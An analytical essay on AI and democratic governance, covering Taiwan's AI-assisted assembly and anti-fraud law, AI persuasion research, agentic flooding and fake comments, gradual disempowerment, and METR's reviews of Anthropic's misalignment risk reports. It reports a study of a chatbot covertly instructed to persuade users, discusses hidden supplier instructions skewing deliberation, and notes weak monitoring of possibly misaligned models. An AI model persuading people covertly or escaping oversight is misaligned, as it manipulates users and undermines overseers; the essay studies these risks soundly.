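Supporters of the feedback loop often cite Taiwan as a place where public agreement did lead a government to act. In early 2024, scammers there were using AI to make fake investment advertisements featuring celebrities such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, took the problem to an AI-assisted citizens' assembly. According to Tang, more than 85 percent of the members were happy with the resulting package of policies and the rest could accept it. The package became law, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025.

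Official records confirm the assembly, the law and a large fall in scam advertisements, but the evidence that the assembly led to the law, and that the law led to the fall, is much weaker.

### The assembly of 23 March 2024

The official record is *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran the event with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, chose participants to match the population by age, gender and region. On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups were made up of people with digital jobs.

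The event was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same questions before and after a discussion. Between the two rounds of questions, the assembly's participants had a handbook of arguments for and against each proposal, watched two short videos, discussed the proposals in their groups and questioned a panel of experts.

Tang recalls that the text messages contained one open question about what to do. The discussion had four set topics. One was whether to strengthen self-regulation by large platforms or supervision by the government. The other three were how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", help users maintain it and raise standards for it. Deepfakes came up under these topics, but scam advertising was not one of the four.

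Tang has described the participants as statistically the same as the wider population. They roughly matched it in age and gender, but about 88 percent had a college or graduate degree. About 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for 54 percent. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which doesn't correct for education.

### What the AI did

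Stanford's platform runs video discussions without a human moderator. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works, and Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes an early version. People queue for turns of at most 45 seconds, and the software prompts quieter participants to speak. It also transcribes the discussion and scores each remark for offensiveness. If a score is too high, the platform asks the listeners whether the remark was offensive, and mutes the speaker for a few minutes if most of them say it was.

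The ministry lists much the same functions for the Taiwanese event. Most of them, such as running a 45-second timer, don't depend on how capable the AI is. A better model might transcribe more accurately or notice sooner that a group had gone off topic. But with only 44 groups, the ministry could also have hired 44 human moderators for the afternoon.

A more capable model might have helped people who argue less fluently. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human?* (2025), the Taiwanese practitioner Yen-Ting Hsu says that equal speaking time doesn't give people equal influence, since some can turn their thoughts into a persuasive case faster than others. This may have mattered in groups where nearly everyone had a degree. Alice Siu, who helps lead the platform project at Stanford, agreed that the problem needed more research and better language models, so the platform evidently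 hadn't solved it a year after the assembly.

In one talk, Tang called the AI "basically a glorified chess clock". In another, Tang said that Taide, a Taiwanese language model, combined the proposals from all 44 groups into one package. Both descriptions could be true if one AI system ran the discussions and Taide worked on the results. Taide doesn't appear in the ministry's record.

If Taide wrote the package, its abilities could have affected which ideas it included. Researchers could test this by having a language model from 2024 and one from 2026 each write a package from the transcripts, then checking whether the two packages contain the same main measures.

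Without such a test, the Taiwan case provides almost no evidence that better AI makes better tools. Nobody compared different models, and the part of the software with a documented role mostly managed a queue and kept time.

### What the participants agreed on

The ministry published the share of participants who supported each proposal after the discussion and how much that share had changed. The pre-discussion figures in this table are calculated from those two numbers.

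| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until someone fixes them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
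| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, summarises the result as about 85 percent support for stronger self-regulation by platforms. Participants didn't choose between self-regulation and a law. At least 71 percent must have agreed both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should.

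The ministry reports no vote on a package. Tang's figure of more than 85 percent may come from a vote missing from the record, or it may be a loose summary of several results close to 85 percent. The difference matters because someone who supports fines in general doesn't necessarily support a rule that makes platforms compensate victims.

The discussion also didn't create the support for tough rules. Nearly 90 percent of participants favoured heavy fines beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards, so a survey of the same people without any discussion would have shown the government slightly more support.

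The discussion may have mattered most for the proposal to disclose algorithms, where support fell by 27.5 points. A government relying on an ordinary poll might have thought this proposal was as popular as the others. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Winkler Partners, doesn't list publishing algorithms among the Act's duties. If officials left this out because of the assembly, then the assembly improved their decision, but the ministry's record doesn't link the omission to the assembly.

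Participants' average score on a knowledge quiz also rose, from 3.48 to 3.97 correct answers. But the ministry reports no comparison group, so the gain could have come from the handbook or the experts. No groups had human moderators, either. The event therefore shows that people can learn and change their minds in an afternoon, but not that AI tools improved the government's decision.

### How much of the Act came from the assembly

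The dates fit Tang's account. The cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly. The legislature passed the main bill, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, on 12 July (Chung, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, 2024), and the president promulgated it on 31 July (Presidential Office, *總統府公報 第 7734號*, 2024). No party had a majority, and Tang says the sign of public will convinced parliament.

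But the government was already moving in this direction. Taipei Times (2023) reported in October 2023 that platforms had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation. Two weeks before the assembly, Tang told legislators that the digital ministry would take over responsibility for large advertising platforms. Taipei Times (2024) reports that Tang also hoped for quick changes to the law on electronic signatures, to make impersonation harder. At the same meeting, an opposition legislator attacked the ministry for failing to curb fraud. The government and the opposition therefore both already had reasons to want a law.

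Much of the package also covered matters the assembly did not discuss. Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* describes longer prison sentences for serious fraud and new police surveillance powers. Participants could have influenced only the clauses about platforms, so judging the assembly's influence requires knowing where those clauses came from.

On a personal website, Tang lists three measures that came out of the assembly. The next table compares them with the closest published survey questions and with the Act.

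| Measure in Tang's account | Closest survey question | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Label unsigned advertisements as probable scams | Labels on AI-generated content | Platforms must verify and disclose who placed and paid for an advertisement |
| Make platforms liable for losses from deepfakes | Heavy fines for platforms | Platforms that neglect their duties may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser |
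| Slow down services that don't comply | Suspension of AI systems that violate standards | The government may restrict traffic or block access after serious violations |

All three have a counterpart in the Act, though the wording differs, and none appears as a survey question. The groups may have discussed these ideas, and the transcripts could confirm this.

The ministry connects the assembly with two clauses of the bill. One bans fraudulent advertisements, and the other requires advertisements to disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person. The second is close to what participants supported. But the ministry says only that the event would "correspond to" the cabinet's recent draft, which would be equally true if officials had written the clauses beforehand. The ministry's earlier press release, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*, doesn't mention the fraud bill,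 and the next step it announces is a meeting about how to evaluate AI models.

The ministry documented the origin of another rule more clearly. Its explanatory note on which platforms were large enough for the Act to cover, *一定規模之網路廣告平臺計算基準總說明*, cited the UK's Online Safety Act as a model. For the advertising clauses, the best evidence would be a draft from before 23 March, because only clauses missing from that draft but present in the May version could have come from the assembly. A government that wants to show an assembly has influence could publish its draft the day before the assembly meets.

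Public agreement may still have helped the bill through parliament. A legislator who already wanted a tough law could have pointed to the assembly to win over a doubtful colleague. Speeches or committee records that cite the assembly would support Tang's claim, though legislators also cite evidence to justify decisions they have already made.

### Why Meta complied

The Act covers Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok, which have had to verify and disclose their advertisers since 1 January 2025. A platform that fails to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice can be fined up to NT$25 million, about $780,000, according to *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024).

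A Reuters investigation, republished in Carrier Management (2025), describes Meta's response using the company's internal documents. After a 2023 law required platforms to verify financial advertisers, Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators, who demanded in 2024 that it verify all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

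The size of the threatened fines explains this. Meta estimated that it earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from advertisements that broke its own rules. At $180,000 each, fines for 1,900 unverified scam advertisements would have equaled that revenue. The assembly's participants had asked whether fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules, and in this case they weren't.

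The actual fines were much smaller, at about $590,000 for four violations in 2025. But Meta accepted verification of all advertisers in Taiwan. Its policy was to do so only where lawmakers required it, and it had decided against spending the roughly $2 billion that worldwide verification would cost. This is strong evidence that the Act, unlike the assembly's own conclusions, binds the companies it covers.

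Another Taiwanese law shows that passing a statute isn't enough. Since 2023, election candidates have been able to ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake, and platforms must act within two days if the police confirm it. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, reports that in three years nobody had used this official procedure for an election deepfake, and blames the safeguards meant to protect free speech. The procedure starts only when a candidate requests it, whereas the fraud law makes platforms check advertisers before anyone complains.

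### How far scam advertisements fell

*United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, compares the worst week of 2024 with the weekly average in June 2026. Detected high-risk financial and investment advertisements fell 99 percent, from 77,484 to about 388, and advertisements impersonating someone fell 98 percent, from 38,139 to about 670. Tang's earlier figure of 94 percent matches the figure the ministry gave Reuters for impersonation. The ministry gave 96 percent for investment scams.

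Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates the fall, but not enough to explain it. Even if a normal week in 2024 had only a tenth as many investment advertisements as the worst week, the fall would still be 95 percent.

The larger problem is that the release doesn't show when the numbers fell. If they had mostly fallen by December 2024, advertiser verification couldn't have been the main cause, because it wasn't compulsory until January. The ministry could help settle this by publishing weekly counts.

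Meta's tests suggest that verification accounts for only part of the fall. In the places that required it, including Taiwan, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29 percent. A 29 percent cut would have lowered the ministry's peak from 77,484 to about 55,000. The effect may have grown as scammers found it harder to open new accounts, but other measures probably caused much of the fall.

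Some of those measures came before the Act. The ministry had been scanning platforms for scam advertisements since December 2023. In a notice carried by Tainan City Government (2024), Google says it began checking financial advertisers in Taiwan in 2022, and LINE says it began actively searching for risky accounts in 2023. Others came with the Act or after it. In September 2024 the ministry opened a website where people can report scams. By July 2026 it had received 1.1 million reports and confirmed about half of them as fraud. The Act deserves some credit for these removals too, because it requires platforms to act on official notices within a day.

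The ministry also counts only the advertisements that its scanner recognises. In Japan, Meta searched its public advertising library for the keywords and celebrity names that people there used to find scams, and deleted the fraudulent advertisements that came up. This removed real scams, but it also made regulators' search results look cleaner. A scanner that always used the same search terms could be misled in the same way. As a check, the ministry could pay a random sample of residents to record the advertisements they see on their phones.

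Scammers may also be trying as hard as ever. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. That averages about 88,000 a week, more than the number of investment advertisements the ministry's scanner found in its worst week. Users are still better off if platforms now stop most scam advertisements before anyone sees them.

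### Where the fraud went

Many scammers target several countries at once, and Meta found that when it blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. Its staff noted that this moved the harm as well as the revenue. The Act still worked for Taiwan, but its worldwide benefit was smaller than the Taiwanese figures suggest.

Fraud can also move to other channels within Taiwan. The ministry's priorities for 2026 include warnings in private messages and on friend requests, which an advertising scanner wouldn't cover. Tang has called the problem "all but solved". That may be nearly true of scam advertisements on the largest platforms, but it doesn't mean that people are losing much less money.

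If such advertisements caused 30 percent of all fraud losses and then disappeared, but scammers replaced half of the lost income through private messages, total losses would fall by only 15 percent.

In November 2024, after the Act had passed but before verification was compulsory, the cabinet acknowledged that fraud cases and the amounts lost were rising. In *全民反詐打擊詐騙 共築信任社會* (2024), it called this a painful phase in bringing fraud under control and argued that there would be more fraud without its efforts. The statement came too early to show whether verification reduced losses. The ministry's July 2026 release includes counts of advertisements and reports but no figure for money lost. The police could help show whether verification reduced losses by recording where each victim first encountered the scammer and publishing losses for each channel.

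### Who the Act governs

The Act regulates platforms that sell advertising space and, through them, advertisers. It covers Google and Meta because they run large advertising platforms, not because they develop advanced AI. A company that released a model able to imitate Jensen Huang's face and voice would have no duties under the Act unless it also ran such a platform.

Some AI systems may still have improved because of it. Platforms now train their detection models on the fraud patterns that the government reports. Better detectors make the ministry's work easier, which resembles the last link of the loop. But they don't close the loop, because they don't help citizens deliberate or officials draft the next law.

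Tang's account leaves out a part of the assembly's work that came closer to governing AI developers. About 88 percent of participants wanted the ministry's AI evaluation centre to test whether language models meet standards for information integrity. On 17 April 2024, the ministry discussed this with international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their models. The ministry does not mention any requirement that they do so.

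Making such tests compulsory would be harder than making Meta verify advertisers. Taiwan could threaten all of Meta's local advertising profits because Meta needs access to people in Taiwan to earn them. But a developer that objected to limits on training a model could give up its Taiwanese customers and train the model elsewhere.

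## How AI can weaken the institutions meant to govern it

Taiwan's fraud law changed Meta's behaviour because the government could recognise a problem, write a rule and enforce it. AI could strengthen or weaken these abilities. People who want to influence an institution can use AI to persuade its members or flood its staff with submissions, and officials who rely on AI may lose the skill to judge its advice.

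In the earlier model of the race, this would make the elasticity e negative. If e were −0.1 and the other starting values stayed the same, governance capacity would stop growing. At the rate of AI progress METR estimates since 2023, capacity would shrink by about 9 percent a year.

There is a good argument that AI will weaken the institutions that govern it unless someone prevents this. For AI to improve governance, someone has to build suitable tools, officials have to use them well, and the results have to bind companies. But a lobbyist, an angry resident and an overworked official can each do some damage to governance just by using AI in the way that suits them.

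### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

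| Persuader | Average change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

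AI seems to beat human debaters mainly by saying more. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. A fact-checker who needed five minutes per claim would take about three hours to check a conversation with 37 claims.

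An organiser who lets an AI system argue for one side gives that side a large advantage. Labelling its messages as AI-generated may not help, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive. Limiting how much the AI can say looks more promising. For example, the 45-second turns on Stanford's deliberation platform would remove much of the advantage an AI speaker gets from being able to say more than people can.

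AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an assembly often votes on the day of the discussion. If the effect shrank by the same proportion each month for ten months, delaying the vote by a month would remove only about a sixth of it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People might be easier to influence if they didn't know that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. Everyone first used the researchers' chatbot for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone,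 whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

The covert version moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. It had a small but detectable effect on a broader measure that combined three questions. The open conversation moved support by 21 points.

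One reason for the difference is that people rarely discussed anything related to basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the covert arguments. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never encountered them. The arguments also had little effect when they appeared. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views didn't change any more. A covert argument typically took up 54 words of a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

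These results are a reason to worry less that an AI company could quietly turn the public against a law it dislikes. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company could go further than the researchers did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, but the company would then be easier to catch.

They are less reassuring about deliberation, where everyone discusses the chosen subject at length. A chatbot that prepares people for an assembly can discuss that subject with them directly, which the covert chatbot had no opening to do. If a supplier's hidden instructions raised support by 15 points, a proposal with 65 percent support would reach the 80 percent that Snohomish County's assembly required. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because in the experiment's open conversations the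 chatbot argued against each person's own view and didn't push everyone in the same direction.

An organiser can check for this, because a chatbot can persuade people only through the arguments in its messages. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders should regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. The organiser could also prepare some participants without AI and compare how the two groups' opinions change, as the October 2026 trial did.

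### More submissions than an institution can read

AI makes it easier to write to an institution, often without reducing the work of responding. This has been a problem for arXiv, the preprint server where many scientists post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little in them. On 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, calling this a stopgap in response to AI. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had still risen, to a record 42,152 in October.

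One month is too short to judge the limit, and submissions might have risen more without it. But a limit per author only reduces submissions from people who would exceed it. Suppose 30,000 authors submit one paper each and 500 submit ten each. A limit of two removes 4,000 of the 35,000 papers. If AI then leads 15 percent more people to submit a single paper, the total rises above 35,000 again.

arXiv has also tried to make careless submissions more costly. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if their papers contain unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Since arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, the rule catches careless authors more easily than careful ones.

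Public bodies can't easily reject people's letters. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) relays a Guardian report that AI-written complaints are overwhelming British institutions. A senior caseworker for the Labour Party estimated that half of the emails the party receives involved some use of AI, and said this had made them harder to handle. Researchers call the problem "agentic flooding".

AI may have improved some of these complaints. A tenant who writes poor English can now explain clearly what is wrong with her flat, and an official who discards her email because it sounds like a chatbot will miss a real problem. The caseworker's estimate doesn't show how many of the emails people would have sent without AI.

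Comments on a draft rule are easier to manage than complaints, because an official can answer a thousand identical comments with one response, while each complaint may need its own investigation. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies do have to address the arguments, which AI can help group.

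But a flood of comments also makes rare objections harder to find. In the earlier example, a random sample of 200 comments had about a 55 percent chance of including at least one from the hospital interpreters. If AI-written comments raised the total from 10,000 to 100,000, that chance would fall to 8 percent. An official relying on a sample to catch the summariser's mistakes would then usually miss the interpreters' comments too.

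### Fake participants

Some public comments don't come from the people whose names are on them. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) reports that US telecom companies hired firms that sent regulators comments in the names of invented and dead people. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in some US communities have received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

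People were faking public comments long before chatbots could write them, so a wave of fakes isn't evidence that AI caused it. But AI can give each fake its own wording and story, which makes the fakes harder to spot.

Some methods of finding agreement are also vulnerable to fake accounts. Polis scores a proposal by multiplying together the shares of each group that support it. In the earlier example, the proposal to delete police scans had 70 percent support in each of two groups, which gave it a bridging score of 0.49. If someone adds fifteen fake accounts that vote alike, and the software treats them as a third group with 5 percent support, the score falls to 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.05, or about 0.02. A few fake accounts may be able to block a proposal this way, though they can't get one approved.

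Choosing participants by lot, as Taiwan and Snohomish County did, is the best defence against fake accounts, because nobody can join without an invitation. This works less well for an open consultation, which is meant to hear from anyone with relevant knowledge. In that case, an organiser could accept arguments from anyone but count votes only from people who have proved who they are.

### AI-drafted ballot initiatives

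In some countries and US states, citizens can put a law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, regards this as a backup for when politicians ignore a widespread demand. AI can draft the law, find likely supporters and write a different appeal to each of them, so he expects such votes to become cheaper and more frequent. He fears that campaigns will no longer have to build the organisations and hold the discussions that once helped people think a proposal through.

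Voters don't get more time when there are more proposals on the ballot. Someone who spends an hour studying the ballot has 20 minutes for each of three proposals, but only five minutes for each of twelve. Requiring more signatures would reduce the number of proposals, but it would hurt volunteers without good AI more than a well-funded campaign.

Altman's main illustration is a fictional 2029 campaign in which AI drafts a law for mass deportations, gathers the signatures in days and helps win 58 percent of the vote. He also mentions real cases, including AI-generated personas in India's 2024 election, but these don't show that AI changed a result. His forecast is plausible because AI is already good at drafting and targeting.

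He proposes marking AI-generated content, building AI platforms in the public interest and having independent experts audit algorithms. None of these would give voters more time. Oregon has tried an approach that might help more. Randomly chosen voters study a ballot measure and write a statement about it for everyone else. AI could help more of these panels meet, and so help voters judge the proposals that AI adds to the ballot.

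### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that an institution could read every submission accurately and still stop responding to what people want. Deger Turan co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced symbiotic improvement.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, competition will push institutions to replace them. Each replacement may be sensible, but people will gradually lose the ability to influence an institution by withholding their work or money. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. People may also find it harder to use one institution to correct another, since companies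 that have grown rich from AI can influence the governments that regulate them.

A regulator listens to hospital interpreters partly because they know where AI models fail. If automated tests could find the same failures, the regulator would write better rules but need the interpreters less, so the public would have less influence over its decisions. Someone who measured only the quality of the rules would miss this loss and conclude that the feedback loop was working.

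The best reply is that people's power doesn't come only from their work. Most pensioners no longer work, but politicians pay close attention to them because they vote. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and remains a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil, and many other oil states are not democracies. That suggests people should secure their rights before governments stop needing their work. It is unclear whether those rights would survive if AI also replaced the police officers, soldiers and clerks who can refuse an unlawful order.

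### A model of declining capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, puts part of this argument into equations. He imagines governments with AI that is at least as capable as people. His main quantity is an institution's capacity to challenge and change what the AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated to AI − 0.09 if people don't use their capacity)

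In a second equation, officials delegate a larger share of decisions when public attention jumps from one crisis to the next. They also delegate more as their capacity falls, because they understand less, and this reduces their capacity further.

With these values, Sahoo finds that after 15 to 20 years, capacity has fallen so far that rebuilding it would cost more than institutions will pay. This takes 40 to 50 years with lower rates of loss and 8 to 12 years with higher ones. He concludes that the outcome doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and that ordinary safeguards, such as a formal way to challenge AI decisions, only delay it.

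But the first equation guarantees this outcome, because nothing in it can raise capacity. Hiring and training have no effect in it, so an institution that delegates even one decision in a hundred declines every year, and changing the rates only changes how fast.

The next table adds training, which raises capacity by 3 points a year up to a maximum of 100. Capacity starts at 100, and the share of delegated decisions stays constant.

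| Decisions delegated | Do staff keep practising? | Capacity after 20 years without training | Long-run capacity with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85 | 100 |
| 50% | Yes | 44 | 75 |
| 100% | No | 2 | 18 |

Training prevents collapse at moderate levels of delegation, but it can't compensate for delegating every decision. If officials delegate more as they lose capacity, as in Sahoo's second equation, an office that starts by delegating half its decisions may end up delegating more.

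The evidence for the rates is weak. Sahoo claims that people lose 10 to 20 percent of a mental skill in a month without practice, but he cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title suggests the opposite. He also tests the model against US federal spending on preventing problems, which he says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right for a budget of several trillion dollars. Even correct figures wouldn't show that delegating to AI causes decline, because for most of that period officials didn't have AI that could take over much of their work.

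His remedies don't depend on the model being right. He wants to protect budgets for long-term work and require people to deliberate about some decisions themselves. He would let AI process information for public forums but not replace the discussion. An office with 1,000 cases a year could start by having staff handle a random 50 without AI. This would keep staff in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the AI's.

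### Does AI destroy institutions?

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They define an institution as the shared norms and values of a field such as law or journalism, which organisations like courts and newspapers put into practice. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts short the reflection and argument that decisions need, and isolates people from each other. They believe these harms result even when people use AI as its makers intended.

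Hartzog and Silbey argue that relying on AI for expertise harms institutions whether the AI is right or wrong. Staff get less practice and pass on less knowledge to new colleagues when it is right, and they have to find and repair its mistakes when it is wrong. Both harms are real, but an institution could still benefit overall if the AI saved enough time or read comments that nobody would otherwise have read. Part of their evidence for lost skill is a survey in which office workers reported thinking less critically when they used AI, but the survey didn't test the workers' skills.

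Hartzog and Silbey make a stronger argument about decisions. If software decides which medical bills an insurer pays, patients may never learn the rule it applies, so they can't object to it. Staff also lose the chance to refuse to apply it. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who didn't report an apparent American missile attack because he suspected, correctly, that the warning was false. They argue that an AI system, with nothing at stake, would have no reason to resist as he did.

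This argument is about AI in general use, and it is weaker against tools designed for deliberation. The Habermas Machine includes a round of criticism, which adds reflection instead of cutting it short. Stanford's platform brought together small groups of Taiwanese strangers who would probably never have met otherwise, which is the opposite of isolation. The chatbot in the October 2026 trial improved the discussions people later had without it.

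The charges apply better to other features of these tools, such as the private writing in the Habermas Machine and the AI agents that speak for people on Habermolt. An official who reads only an AI summary may gradually lose their sense of which objections matter. The risk therefore seems to depend on whether the tool prepares people to meet and decide or does those things for them. DemocracyNext makes a similar distinction about participants' own skills.

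Hartzog and Silbey also quote the historian Jill Lepore's statement that the plan for people to help draft a constitution for AI "never happened". Members of the public did help draft one in 2023, for Collective Constitutional AI, but Lepore's complaint is partly fair because they had no power to make Anthropic use it.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that the article never makes clear what it compares AI with. In the abstract reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says the article seems to judge AI against institutions as they ought to be rather than as they are. Paul Horwitz's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives Perlman's example of someone who can't afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect AI advice may be no advice. Horwitz also says Perlman drafted the reply with Claude's help.

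Whether AI improves or weakens deliberation depends on what would have happened without it. AI moderators are an improvement for a town whose hearings usually attract six people, but they may be a loss for one that already runs good assemblies. Horwitz finds the reply somewhat beside the point, because he thinks the article is valuable mainly for its question about what AI does to the habits and roles that hold an institution together. He suspects that AI is speeding up a decline already under way. Marcus praises the article highly in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, but he wants its title to specify generative AI because the critique concerns current approaches, not every possible one.

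### Warning signs

An institution can watch for these problems, but most of the signs also have harmless explanations.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Officials overrule fewer AI recommendations | The AI makes fewer mistakes | Plant some known mistakes and see how many they catch |
| Fewer staff can do the work without AI | The office no longer needs that task | Ask what would happen if the tool failed for a month |
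| Submissions grow faster than the number of real people behind them | A few people have a lot to report | Contact a random sample of senders |
| Opinions shift after people use a tool | They learned something | Compare them with people who got the same facts without it |

Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 12 percent of cases and officials overrule it in 10 percent, always correctly. They catch 83 percent of its mistakes. A few years later, they overrule it in only 4 percent of cases, still always correctly. If the system now makes mistakes in 5 percent of cases, officials catch 80 percent of them, and their review works about as well as before. If it still makes mistakes in 12 percent, they catch only a third. Officials overrule the system equally often in both situations, so the office needs the planted mistakes to tell them apart.

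To test whether staff can work without AI, a manager could switch off the tool for a day each year, give them old cases and have outsiders score the results. The manager should look at individual scores as well as the average, because an office where one experienced person does all the difficult cases will lose the skill when that person retires. Sahoo suggests tracking how long experts stay in jobs focused on preventing problems, which could give an earlier warning. He also suggests comparing how long people take to decide with how long AI takes to make a recommendation. That gap will widen whenever AI gets faster, so the time officials spend checking each recommendation is probably more informative.

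*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a box on the US government's comment form that let anyone claim to represent up to 999,999 people. In a test, the count for one proposed rule jumped from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000. The box stayed on the form through years of AI progress, until the government removed it in September 2026.

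An office could instead contact 200 randomly chosen people from the listed senders. If 40 say they never sent the comment, about a fifth of the comments are probably fake, give or take five or six percentage points. The office should keep a separate count of people it can't reach, since a real person may not answer.

All these checks need a baseline, because an office that starts measuring three years after it adopts AI won't know what its staff could do before. Someone also has to know the right answers in the cases where mistakes are planted, so the office should save a few hundred solved cases while it still employs people who can solve them.

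## When overseers depend on the companies they oversee

An office can test its own tools on old cases that its staff have solved, but it has no comparable way to check what happens inside an AI company, because the company holds the records and decides who sees them. In the earlier example, one AI company supplies the model that summarises comments for the regulator, and other companies hold the evidence the regulator needs to write its rule. All of these companies have a financial interest in the result.

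### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the evaluation group METR reviews parts of them. METR has tended to accept the conclusions while criticising the evidence for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but METR's own tests and other later evidence supported the conclusion.

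In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had judged this risk low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

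This result is awkward for the feedback loop, which relies on AI becoming more capable. If models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, there is less reason to trust them each time they improve.

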